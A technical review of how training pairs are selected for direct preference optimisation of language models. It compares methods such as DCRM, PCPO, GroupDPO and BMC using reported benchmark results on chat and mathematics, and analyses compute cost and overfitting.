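Huang and Goyal trained three small chat models with DPO on 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They varied where the responses came from and how they chose the pairs. Their main test was AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions on which a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The scores here are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's taste for long answers. Across the trained models, the average properties of the training pairs had these correlations with the gain in win rate:

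| Property of the training pairs | Correlation with gain |
|---|---|
| Edit distance | −0.51 |
| Log-probability difference | −0.55 |
| Reward margin | 0.43 |
| DCRM | 0.59 |

Closer pairs and larger margins both correlated with larger gains. DCRM had the strongest correlation, but its lead over the log-probability difference was small and means little with at most a few dozen trained models. DCRM's correlation was 0.49 on Arena-Hard, another chat test, and only 0.20 on MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations. Closeness also partly reflected the source of the responses. Pairs from one model tend to be closer than pairs from two models, and training on a model's own responses may help for reasons other than closeness.

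A better test holds the source constant and changes only the choice of pairs. With five responses per prompt from each source, Huang and Goyal compared the pair with the largest reward margin with the pair that had the highest DCRM:

| Trained model | Source of responses | Largest margin | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Itself | 22.36 | 22.41 |
| | Mistral | 15.49 | 17.42 |
| | Gemma 2 and Mistral | 16.20 | 16.82 |
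| Llama-3.2-1B | Itself | 22.80 | 24.77 |
| | Mistral | 19.43 | 21.73 |
| | Gemma 2 and Mistral | 21.72 | 24.53 |
| Gemma-2B | Itself | 27.03 | 28.08 |
| | Mistral | 22.96 | 26.71 |
| | Llama 3 and Mistral | 24.41 | 26.14 |

DCRM won all nine comparisons, by 1.8 points on average. A single win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points by the formula in Miller's paper, so few of the gains would be convincing alone, but winning all nine is good evidence that avoiding needless differences helps in chat. The gain was smallest with Llama 2's own responses. Huang and Goyal suspect these responses were already so alike that choosing the pair with the largest margin added little distance.

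### Similarity without a quality gap

To find out which parts of the score matter, Huang and Goyal removed them one at a time and chose new pairs from Llama 2's own responses:

| Pairs chosen by | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.57 | 5.41 | 8.90 |
| Full DCRM | 22.41 | 5.67 | 16.07 |
| DCRM without log-probability difference | 22.10 | 5.59 | 15.62 |
| DCRM without edit distance | 24.04 | 5.51 | 14.61 |
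| DCRM without reward margin | 14.81 | 5.54 | 12.97 |

In chat, choosing pairs only for their similarity loses most of the possible improvement. Without the reward margin, the method picks the two most similar of the five responses and keeps less than a quarter of its AlpacaEval gain. Edit distance alone did even worse, at 13.97.

Removing edit distance gave the best AlpacaEval score in the table but lowered the scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Across all nine comparisons, AlpacaEval fell in six when edit distance was removed, and in all nine when the log-probability difference was removed, though sometimes by almost nothing. The two distances seem to be partly interchangeable, with the log-probabilities adding a little. This mildly supports PCPO's use of probabilities as well as edit distance, although PCPO uses them differently.

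### Two checks on mathematics

All of this training was on chat data. Huang and Goyal also tested their Llama 2 models on GSM8K, where the model solved 23.28% of the problems before this training. Training on the pairs of its own responses with the largest reward margins lowered this to 21.51%, while training on the pairs chosen by DCRM left it at 23.35%. With Mistral's responses, the largest-margin pairs gave 21.76% and DCRM's gave 22.14%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. DCRM may have prevented a small loss, but it didn't make the model better at mathematics.

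In a pilot experiment on mathematics, Huang and Goyal trained Llama 2 with human-written GSM8K solutions as the chosen responses and the model's own solutions as the rejected ones. Accuracy fell from 23.88% to 18.20%, and the model began to repeat itself and write nonsensical calculations. The human solutions contained more digits than the model's, and the model wrote more digits after training. In a similar experiment on chat, where Gemma's responses were always chosen over Mistral's, the model used more emojis after training.

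In both experiments, the chosen and rejected responses came from different writers, so every habit of one writer was correlated with the label. When one model writes both responses, as in IRPO (apart from its added human solutions) and PCPO, most such habits appear in chosen and rejected responses alike. A right solution might begin with Maria and a wrong one with the shop, but over thousands of pairs the reverse should happen about as often. Differences like these make training noisier without consistently pushing the model in a wrong direction. Most-similar pairing can reduce this noise, but sampling from one model has already removed most of the consistent differences, which do more harm. We should therefore expect only a modest gain from matching, which is consistent with the size of PCPO's lead.

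### Selection by reward margin

Without DCRM, developers usually choose pairs by the reward margin alone, often by setting a minimum, as the LLM-jp-4 team did. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports results for minimum rating gaps from one to five points. As the minimum rose, the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, yet the length-controlled win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%, peaking at a minimum gap of three points. The result is hard to interpret because the mix of pairs and the number of training steps changed along with the gap. A few pairs with large gaps may train the model as well as many ordinary ones, or the model may have needed very few pairs of any kind.

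A large margin is also only as reliable as the reward model that produced it. According to *Less is More* (2025), pairs with the largest margin under one strong reward model can be ambiguous under another that does about as well on a standard test. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reward model scores the wrong answer 6.2 points higher, while the model in training scores the right one 5.5 points higher. A rule that selects pairs with the largest disagreement between the two models would give this mislabelled pair a very high score of 11.7.

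Their own score, alignment potential, avoids this by subtracting the sizes of the two margins:

$$M_{AP}=|r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)|-|\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)|$$

The example now scores 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. DPO's implicit rewards are all zero before training, so the researchers substitute $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token. A pair therefore scores highly when the reward model rates one response much higher than the other and the language model assigns both about the same probability per token. DCRM favours nearly the same kind of pair, but it divides by the distance instead of subtracting it and also counts edits.

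Huang and colleagues trained two chat models on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential. These models beat versions trained on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval, and also beat versions trained on pairs selected by either margin alone. So results from two scores with different formulas support choosing pairs with a large quality gap and a small difference in probability, at least for chat.

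### How bad should the rejected response be?

If a larger gap were always better, the best rejected response would be the worst one available. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this by sampling 200 responses to each prompt and scoring them with a reward model. They then picked out the best response, the worst, and the ones nearest to five points in between, given by the mean score $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ (here a measure of spread, not the function in the DPO loss). Pairing the seven in every possible way gave 21 training sets, and they trained four models on each. When the chosen response was always the best of the 200, the AlpacaEval win rates were:

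| Rejected response | Llama-3 base | Llama-3 Instruct | Mistral base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| $\mu$ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

Rejected responses almost as good as the chosen one gave the worst results by far. With them, the Llama-3 Instruct model reached 25.9%, barely above the 23.8% it scored before preference training. The loss on these pairs hardly fell during training, which suggests that the model couldn't distinguish the two responses.

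Rejecting the worst response also worked poorly for three of the four models. Xiao and colleagues call the worst of 200 responses a statistical outlier and suspect that the model overfits to such cases. They conclude that the rejected response should lie two standard deviations below the mean. That point gave the best results for every model, but for Llama-3 Instruct anything from there up to the mean worked about equally well. Their practical rule is to reject the worst of five random responses, which in a normal distribution lies on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. There is good evidence for avoiding both extremes but only weak evidence for an exact best point.

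This was also chat training, and it had little effect on maths scores. Llama-3 Instruct solved 75.1% of GSM8K problems before training and between 75.2% and 77.3% after training with the practical rule, depending on the number of samples.

### Better chosen responses or a wider gap?

Improving the chosen response and worsening the rejected one both widen the quality gap, so an experiment that changes only one of them can't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of better chosen responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* by comparing training sets that differed in either the gap or the quality of the chosen responses and were at least roughly matched in the other. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and averaged three runs for each result.

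| Change to the training pairs | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, large gap throughout | 24.3 → 33.0 | 80.5 → 81.2 |
| Better chosen responses, small gap throughout | 21.3 → 28.4 | 78.0 → 80.8 |
| Gap widened from 1.92 to 3.54, same chosen responses | 31.6 → 33.0 | 81.3 → 81.2 |
| Gap widened from 1.34 to 4.51, same chosen responses | 28.4 → 29.2 | 80.8 → 80.5 |

Improving the chosen responses added seven to nine points on AlpacaEval, while widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses added about one. On GSM8K, widening the gap added nothing. Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses.

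They support this with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of the chosen and rejected responses. If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, and the best model imitates the chosen responses. But the proof assumes that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. Most-similar pairing breaks this assumption because it picks the chosen response based on the rejected one. The formula also has no term for how responses are paired, so it can't be used to judge whether matching helps.

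Geng and colleagues started from the same Tülu model and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They built 21 training sets from seven Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, always choosing the larger model's response over the smaller one's. The average quality gap strongly predicted the average gain on 11 tests until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, after which wider gaps brought no further improvement. The chosen responses only had to be about as good as those of the model being trained. Training on responses from a 3-billion-parameter model, chosen over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, raised the Tülu model's score on the MATH test from 31.2% to 42.6%. The original Tülu 3 pairs, made with much stronger models, produced the same score.

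The two papers agree that widening the quality gap eventually stops helping. The gaps in Pan and colleagues' experiments may all have been past that point, though the two papers' scales aren't comparable. The papers disagree about the chosen responses. The tests may be part of the reason, since Pan and colleagues' largest effect is on AlpacaEval, which rewards style as well as substance. The disagreement matters less for mathematics with self-sampled solutions, because the chosen responses are the model's own correct solutions. Whichever ones a pairing method picks, they are likely to be roughly as good as the model itself.

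A positive quality gap doesn't guarantee a gain either. When Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu model to prefer responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 14- or 32-billion-parameter ones, it got worse. Both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely during training, an instance of likelihood displacement. The researchers suspect this is especially harmful when even the rejected responses are much better than the model's own.

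### Right and wrong reasoning

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study this question for reasoning and separate two kinds of quality gap. The generator-level gap is the difference in ability between the model that wrote the chosen responses and the model that wrote the rejected ones. The sample-level gap is the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair. They measured the sample-level gap by having another language model rate each solution from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including correct arithmetic and step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before).

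They first widened the generator-level gap by having stronger and stronger models write the chosen solutions, while a 3-billion-parameter model wrote all the rejected ones. The average gap in step coherence rose from 0.96 to 2.08 points. As the gap grew, Nemotron-8B, the model they trained, hardly gained on mathematics but improved steadily on science questions and code. All the training problems were mathematical, and the researchers suggest that the model was already too good at mathematics to gain much more.

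Next they tested how much correctness matters. They took solutions to 3,500 problems, all written by the 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and paired them in each of the four possible ways: right over wrong, right over right, wrong over wrong and wrong over right. All four pairings, even wrong over right, improved on the untrained model's mathematics average of about 71.1%. Right over wrong scored highest, at 73.0%, and wrong over wrong lowest, at 71.9%. On science questions, the four scores were within 0.7 points of each other.

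Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that much of what the model learns is about the quality of the reasoning rather than the answer. The reversed pairs are hard to explain this way, because swapping the chosen and rejected responses exactly reverses the DPO gradient at the start of training. If the model learned something useful from the right-over-wrong pairs, it should at first have learned the opposite from the same pairs reversed. When Geng and colleagues reversed their own pairs, preferring a weaker model's responses to a stronger one's, the average score did fall, from 63.9 to 63.2.

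The gains that Lee and colleagues found in both directions therefore probably don't come from the contrast within the pairs. They could come from chance, or from keeping the best-performing checkpoint of each run, which inflates a score slightly if they judged checkpoints on the test problems. The experiment shows only that correctness made little difference for this model and these problems, not that it is unimportant in general.

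In their last experiment, they ranked pairs by the size of the quality gap. They started with 16,500 pairs, each with a chosen solution from a 32-billion-parameter model and a rejected one from the 3-billion-parameter model, and kept the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 with the largest gap on one of the five criteria. On hard mathematics problems, the model trained on all the pairs scored 60%, and the models trained on 5,000 pairs all scored within 0.65 points of that. Even training on 1,000 pairs raised the score by up to 2.3 points over the model without preference training.

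Step coherence was the most consistent criterion for selecting pairs. But 87% of the top 1,000 pairs by step coherence were also in the top 1,000 by strategy coherence, which rates the overall plan, so the experiment can hardly separate their effects. More seriously, Lee and colleagues report no run on 5,000 random pairs, a third of the data. If such a run had done as well, the quality gap would not explain the result.

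### When the answer is known

In mathematics, the quality gap comes from checking the answer, which makes the results for DCRM and PCPO easier to reconcile. If a right solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the numerator of DCRM is 0.231 for every right–wrong pair, so DCRM varies only with the distance between the two solutions. Choosing the pair with the highest DCRM then means choosing the most similar pair.

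In the apple problem, chosen A differs from the rejected solution by one edit, with 12 instead of 7. If the model gives those two numbers equal probability, the pair's DCRM score is 0.231/2, or 0.12. Chosen B, with its different wording, can score at most 0.03. Chosen C, which repeats the mistake before correcting it, can score at most 0.04, because its extra words count as edits. Selecting by DCRM would therefore give chosen A, whereas selecting by PCPO's own score would give chosen C.

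In chat, two similar responses may not differ in quality. The closest pair out of five may differ only in a few synonyms, so a preference label on it would be close to random. But two solutions with different final answers must differ in something that matters, however similar they are. This is probably why similarity alone did so badly in Huang and Goyal's ablation, while PCPO, which uses similarity only after sorting by correctness, did at least as well as its rivals. Where answers can't be checked reliably, a method like PCPO would need another measure of quality before matching responses by similarity.

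Correctness is still an incomplete measure of quality, since some right answers come from bad reasoning. Ratings like those of Lee and colleagues could identify such cases. A combined score would keep the right–wrong labels and divide the gap in step coherence between two solutions by their edit distance. None of these papers tests such a score, although it would need only the solutions a method like PCPO already samples and a model to rate them.

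Training can also use the two criteria at different stages. The method in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) first pairs the best strategy for a problem with each alternative, so that the quality gaps are large. Once the model has learned which strategy to use, the second phase compares solutions that follow the same strategy, prioritising pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.15, to teach finer improvements in individual steps. Xiao and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about gaps that small, but their pairs were chat responses with no shared strategy, so responses with similar scores could still differ in many irrelevant ways.

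## What does dropping the other pairs do to cost and overfitting?

PCPO trains on one pair for each wrong response and drops the other combinations. This takes much less compute than running every combination separately, though a newer technique can train on all of them with roughly the same total compute as PCPO. Dropping pairs also changes which problems supply most of the training data. That could affect overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training examples that don't help with new problems.

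### Where the time goes

Yang and colleagues report these times for one round of PCPO on eight Nvidia A800 GPUs:

| Stage | Hours | Share | What the time depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling responses | 3.2 | 36% | Number and length of responses |
| Building pairs | 1.2 | 13% | Number of right–wrong combinations and the square of their length |
| Training | 4.5 | 51% | Number and length of pairs kept |
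| Total | 8.9 | | |

IRPO and ScPO take 7.7 hours. PCPO takes 1.2 hours longer, which is exactly the time it spends building pairs, so all three methods presumably train for about the same time on about the same number of pairs. If so, PCPO's higher scores don't come from more training data.

An edit-distance table has one cell for each token in one response matched with each token in the other, so two 300-token solutions need 90,000 cells. With up to 64 response pairs per problem and 15,000 problems in a round, the total is at most 86 billion cells. One processor core computing 100 million cells a second would finish in about 14 minutes. But the work grows with the product of the two lengths, so the same core would take about a week for solutions of 8,000 tokens, which are common in newer reasoning models.

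Token probabilities scale better because they can be computed once per response. A problem then needs 16 passes, whereas scoring both responses afresh for every pair could take 128. Some of this work need not be extra, because DPO needs the reference model's probabilities anyway.

The edit-distance shortlist saves little time, since it rules out few candidates and PCPO has to compute every distance to rank the candidates. It would save more with larger samples.

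Dropping pairs matters most during training. If we again assume that every number of right responses from 1 to 15 is equally common, a problem has 45 right–wrong pairs on average, of which PCPO keeps eight. If training time grew in proportion to the number of pairs, training on every pair separately would take about 25 hours a round instead of 4.5.

### Which problems supply the pairs

The table below gives the number of pairs each of four rules produces from one problem with 16 responses, calculated from the rules rather than counted in training data. The last row is again based on the assumption that all difficulties are equally common.

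| Right responses | All pairs | IRPO (ten per problem) | One per wrong response (PCPO) | Each response used once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 1 |
| 4 | 48 | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| 8 | 64 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 48 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of pairs from problems with four or fewer right responses | 19% | 27% | 45% | 16% |

All-pairs training gives the most weight to problems that the model solves about half the time. PCPO gives more weight to hard problems, which supply nearly half of its pairs here. Their share would be higher for a weak model on competition problems, because most problems would be hard.

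On the hardest problems, where only one response is right, similarity does not affect which pairs are chosen. All-pairs training, PCPO and random pairing with one pair per wrong response all produce the same 15 pairs.

The NLL term then raises the lone right response's probability in each of those pairs. In a problem with eight right and eight wrong responses, by contrast, each right response appears once on average. The model therefore has far more opportunity to memorise the wording of a lone right response. PCPO's similarity weights probably reduce this effect a little, since the only candidate will often match poorly and get a low score.

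A correct answer is also most likely to be a fluke when it is the only one among the model's attempts at a problem. Suppose faulty reasoning reaches the correct number one time in 100. About 15% of the problems the model can't really solve would still produce at least one "right" response in 16 attempts, and nearly always just one. Pairing that response with the 15 wrong ones would add 15 pairs in which the preferred solution is faulty.

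### Caps on pairs per problem

A cap on the number of pairs per problem would limit this. PCPO's rule has none, whereas Pang and colleagues take a fixed number of pairs from every problem. Hwang and colleagues began without a limit, then set a maximum of eight pairs per problem because they worried that problems with nearly equal numbers of right and wrong solutions would supply too many pairs and cause overfitting. With 100 solutions per problem, each used only once, a single problem could have supplied 50 pairs.

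Hwang and colleagues add that they rarely saw such cases, but their counts suggest that the cap mattered. They left it out for one model, Mistral-7B on GSM8K, and got 56,443 pairs. About 62% of the 7,473 training problems gave four or more pairs, and another 30% gave one to three. With a cap of eight pairs per problem, that would be at most about 43,800 pairs, so the cap would have removed more than a fifth of the data. They don't compare the same model with and without the cap, so whether it reduces overfitting is unknown.

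In PCPO, the same cap would instead remove pairs from problems with fewer than eight right responses and leave the balanced problems unchanged. Under the assumption used above, the share of pairs from problems with four or fewer right responses would fall from 45% to 35%. Dividing each pair's loss by the number of pairs from its problem would give every problem equal weight without discarding any pairs.

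### What happened to diversity

Hwang and colleagues also provide the most detailed evidence on overfitting. During DPO training, they tracked how often the chosen response had a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. This share soon approached 100%, compared with the 60–70% they cite from the original DPO work. They suspect that the model quickly learned to tell chosen from rejected responses on its limited set of training problems, which may be overfitting.

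But they also give an explanation other than overfitting, which is that different versions of the model wrote the chosen and rejected responses. Their pairing rule may have contributed too, since it deliberately matched solutions that were far apart, which should be easier to separate. Close pairs might take longer to reach 100% accuracy, though nobody seems to have measured this for PCPO. In any case, high accuracy on the training pairs doesn't prove overfitting, which has to be tested on new problems.

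Hwang and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each MATH test problem from DeepSeek-Math-7B after different kinds of training. They compared DPO and their own step-level method, Self-Explore, with supervised fine-tuning on either the original solutions or the model's own correct ones. The two preference-trained models produced more similar solutions, as measured by the distance between the solutions' embeddings from another language model. They also produced fewer distinct final answers, and a larger share of their solutions gave the most common answer.

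Self-Explore made the average sample more accurate but the samples less useful as a set. Its accuracy across all 100 samples was 36.7%, against 33.6% for fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions. DPO with ordinary pairs barely improved on fine-tuning, at 33.7%. With a majority vote, however, the model fine-tuned on its own solutions overtook Self-Explore at six samples, and the one fine-tuned on the original solutions overtook it at 15. Both fine-tuned models were also more likely than Self-Explore to find at least one correct answer in a large number of attempts. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the Self-Explore model being overconfident and settling on one answer even when it is wrong.

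PCPO's published scores aren't enough to tell whether it causes the same loss of diversity. Voting over eight answers was more accurate with PCPO than with the untrained model in all 16 combinations of model and test, so any loss wasn't severe enough to make voting worse. For Llama on GSM8K, voting's advantage over a single answer shrank from 10.3 points to 6.1 with PCPO, and shrank less with IRPO and ScPO. On MATH-500, PCPO increased the advantage from 3.4 points to 5.2. A fair test would compare PCPO, IRPO and ScPO against supervised fine-tuning at 50 or 100 samples, where Hwang and colleagues found the clearest differences.

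### Training on every pair with one pass per response

The main practical reason to drop pairs is the cost of training on them, and Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *GroupDPO*, remove most of that cost. They treat all the responses to one prompt as a group. For $p$ right and $q$ wrong responses, the all-pairs loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}}=\frac{1}{pq}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}-\log\sigma(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)$$

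Dividing each problem's loss by its number of pairs, $pq$, gives every problem the same total weight, whether it has 15 pairs or 64. Training on all pairs therefore doesn't have to favour problems of medium difficulty, which have the most pairs.

This loss can be computed by running the whole group through the model together, but the computer must then keep the intermediate results for every response in memory until it has computed the gradient. Processing the pairs one by one needs little memory but runs the same responses through the model repeatedly.

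Leng and colleagues avoid both problems by working in two steps. The model first reads every response without storing anything for the gradient, which gives all the implicit rewards. From these, a program calculates how strongly the loss depends on each one:

$$c_i=-\frac{1}{pq}\sum_{j}\sigma(\hat r_j-\hat r_i)\qquad\qquad c_j=\frac{1}{pq}\sum_{i}\sigma(\hat r_j-\hat r_i)$$

where $i$ is a right response and $j$ a wrong one. It then holds these coefficients fixed and minimises the sum of $c_k\hat r_k$ over all the responses. By the chain rule, this substitute loss has exactly the same gradient as the original. Since it is a plain sum, the computer can process each response separately and clear the memory before the next.

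Suppose that partway through training, two right responses have implicit rewards of 1 and 0, and two wrong ones have 0 and −1. The right responses then have coefficients of −0.10 and −0.19, and the wrong ones have 0.19 and 0.10. Training pushes about twice as hard on the right response that has not yet become more likely and the wrong one that has not yet become less likely as it does on the other two.

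At the start of a round, every implicit reward is zero, and the coefficients reduce to $-1/(2p)$ for each right response and $1/(2q)$ for each wrong one. The first step simply raises the average right response and lowers the average wrong one. Something similar holds for selected pairs. If they all count equally, the total gradient at the start depends on how often each response appears and not on which response it appears with. Most-similar pairing therefore has its first effect through the right responses it picks often, rarely or never. Who is matched with whom begins to matter later, when the $\sigma$ factors of the pairs diverge. (PCPO's similarity weights and the division of the data into small batches make some difference from the start.)

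The next table counts how many times the model must process a response and compute its gradient, for one problem with 16 responses:

| Method | 8 right, 8 wrong | 1 right, 15 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, one by one | 128 | 30 |
| All pairs, two-step method | 16 | 16 |
| PCPO's pairs, one by one | 16 | 30 |

The two-step method also needs 16 passes without gradients, each taking perhaps a third as much compute as a full pass. PCPO's pairs need 16 full passes on average across problems of every difficulty, so all-pairs training would take about a third more compute. Training would take 6 hours instead of PCPO's 4.5, but the 1.2 hours of building pairs would no longer be needed. The whole round would take roughly 9.2 hours instead of 8.9. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that keeping one pair per wrong response saves little time. PCPO could use the same technique on its own pairs,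 and would then process a lone right response once instead of 15 times.

Leng and colleagues measured the peak memory each method needed beyond the model and the optimiser on a single 80 GB Nvidia H100 GPU. Processing the whole group together often ran out of memory with large groups or long responses. With the two-step method, the extra memory stayed nearly constant as the group grew, and each training step took only modestly longer. The two-step method's gradient is exact for ordinary optimisers such as AdamW, but not for methods that also use second derivatives.

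### One pair against many

Leng and colleagues also tested whether the additional pairs improve the model. In their main experiment, 16 different models wrote responses to general instruction prompts, and a reward model scored them. For the two smaller models they trained, the eight best responses formed the positive group and the eight worst the negative group, which gives 64 pairs. The 32-billion-parameter model used smaller groups. All runs included an NLL term. These are averages over mathematics tests:

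| Trained model | One random pair | Best against worst | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 21.4 | 21.4 | 22.3 |
| OLMo 3, 7B | 46.5 | 51.1 | 52.2 |
| OLMo 3.1, 32B | 52.8 | 59.4 | 59.6 |

Training on all pairs beat training on one random pair by 5.7 and 6.8 points on the two OLMo models, but most of that advantage vanished when the single pair consisted of the best and worst responses. This supports PCPO's idea that choosing pairs well can make up for having fewer of them, although the pair here was chosen by quality gap, and the responses came from models of very different ability.

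The returns also diminish quickly. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 46.5 when trained on one random pair per prompt, and 48.8, 51.3 and 52.2 when trained on 4, 16 and 64 pairs. These gains may come less from the extra pairs than from the extra responses. Every run went through the same prompts once, so a model trained on 64 pairs saw 16 responses per prompt, while one trained on a single pair saw two. Comparing the 64-pair run with a run on eight pairs that used each response once would show how much the other 56 pairs add, but Leng and colleagues don't report such a run.

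A second experiment is much closer to PCPO's setting. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program marked each solution right or wrong. The model kept training on its own fresh solutions. It averaged 45.7% over six mathematics tests with one random pair per problem and 46.6% with all pairs. On MATH-500, it scored higher with one pair, 85.4% against 83.4%. Half of the tests have only 30 or 40 problems, so the average could easily be off by a point or two, and the 0.9-point lead from using all pairs could be chance.

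Comparing the average implicit reward of the right responses with that of the wrong ones, without forming pairs, scored 47.6%. The difference from all-pairs training is again within the likely error. If a method can do this well without pairs, better matching would probably bring only a modest gain.

Without the NLL term, training on more pairs was also less stable. When the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained on all pairs without this term, its average mathematics score fell from 42.6% after 300 steps to 3.1% at the end of training. With one random pair per prompt, it scored 42.8% at the end. The smaller Gemma model lost about half its score even with one pair per prompt, so using fewer pairs doesn't always prevent the collapse. PCPO's loss includes the NLL term, which prevented the collapse in these experiments regardless of the number of pairs.

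### Choosing comparisons under a fixed budget

If people have to judge the responses, every comparison costs money, so dropping pairs is unavoidable. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) study which pairs to keep when many responses to each prompt can be generated cheaply but only $n$ pairs are sent to human judges.

For each candidate pair, let $g$ be the gradient of the difference between the two implicit rewards. It describes which changes to the model would affect how it ranks the pair. If $D$ is the rule for choosing pairs, $\Sigma_D$ is the average of $gg^\top$ over the pairs it chooses, a matrix that measures how much they reveal about each direction in which the model could change. A second matrix, $I$, measures how much the model's behaviour depends on each direction. Han and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the trained model falls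 short of the best possible one by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

The dagger marks a kind of inverse, and tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries. When the directions don't interact, this is the sum of each direction's importance divided by the information about it. The best rule makes the sum small by choosing comparisons that add information about important directions where the other pairs provide little. Han and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so no other way of learning from the same comparisons could do much better on average.

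In this theory, near-duplicates are of little use, because when two responses are almost the same to the model, $g$ is close to zero and the pair adds almost nothing to $\Sigma_D$. Han and colleagues have to assume that each prompt has some clearly different responses, because otherwise no number of comparisons would be enough.

The kind of difference between paired responses matters, so this does not necessarily count against most-similar pairing. Suppose a model can change only its wording and its arithmetic, and only the arithmetic matters. A close pair differs by 1 in arithmetic and 0 in wording, while a distant pair differs by 1 in arithmetic and 3 in wording.

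| Pairs chosen | Value of the trace (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Close pairs only | 1 |
| Distant pairs, with better arithmetic equally often in either wording | 1 |
| Distant pairs, with better arithmetic always in the same wording | No limit: the two can't be told apart |
| Half close pairs, half distant pairs of the last kind | 2 |

Close pairs are no better than distant ones if the differences in wording balance out across pairs, as they roughly should when all the pairs come from a single model. They become useful when a style consistently goes with the right answer, because training needs them to separate the two. This calculation applies to a large number of pairs, though. With few pairs, the wording will rarely balance exactly, so close pairs should have some advantage.

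Han and colleagues tested their rule mainly against arbitrary selection. In one experiment, GPT-2-large wrote eight continuations for each of 175 film-review prompts, and the rule picked one pair per prompt for DPO. The resulting model balanced positive sentiment and closeness to the reference model better than one trained on arbitrary pairs. In another, they selected 50% or 60% of 160,800 existing pairs of assistant responses and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on them, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The selected pairs again beat arbitrary ones, although in this experiment the rule only chose among existing pairs and did not decide which responses to pair.

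None of these tests involved mathematics, where a program can check all 16 solutions with very little computation and so label all 64 pairs at once. The theory also assumes noisy judgements, whereas checking the answers gives even very close pairs reliable labels. Han and colleagues' criterion could still help choose pairs in mathematics when computing time is short, and running it on PCPO's samples would show whether it selects the same close pairs.

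## Can close pairs be written instead of found?

PCPO can only match a wrong solution with right solutions that the model happened to sample. If none of them is similar, even the closest is a poor match. Several teams have instead created close pairs, either by editing one response to produce its partner or by branching, where the model continues in two ways from the same beginning. Both approaches can raise accuracy in mathematics. The gains from editing are fairly small, while those from branching have been larger but seem to come partly from cutting the rejected response short.

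### When the samples contain no close match

Hard problems yield few right solutions. Even when Hwang and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem from Mistral-7B, they got no right solution to 27% of the MATH training problems, and fewer than four to 51%. Easy problems can yield too few wrong solutions. DeepSeek-Math solved 99% of the GSM8K training problems at least once, but only 90% of them gave a pair of right and wrong solutions, because on some problems all 100 solutions were right.

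Even a problem with many correct and incorrect solutions may not offer a close match. Suppose two solutions that have matched so far have a 95% chance of matching at the next token. The chance that they share their first 150 tokens is then $0.95^{150}$, or about one in 2,200. At 99% per token, it rises to 22%. Long shared openings are therefore common only where the model almost always picks the same next token.

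### Correcting the wrong answer

Jiang, Huang and colleagues introduced a rewriting method called BMC in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). They start with ordinary pairs, in which the chosen response is a dataset's reference solution and the rejected one is the model's own attempt. They show both to GPT-4 and ask it to correct the attempt while changing as few words as possible. The corrected attempt replaces the reference solution as the chosen response. If GPT-4 replies that the attempt is already good enough, they discard the pair. This removed 31% of the question-answering pairs and 43% of the mathematics pairs. They trained the ordinary DPO models on the same filtered data.

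The table gives average accuracy over four tests of each kind for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The last row adds BMC's own loss, which gives extra weight to the tokens that differ.

| Training | Question answering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None after fine-tuning | 59.0 | 47.6 |
| DPO on the original pairs | 61.3 | 48.3 |
| DPO on the rewritten pairs | 63.4 | 49.1 |
| BMC's loss on the rewritten pairs | 65.1 | 49.6 |

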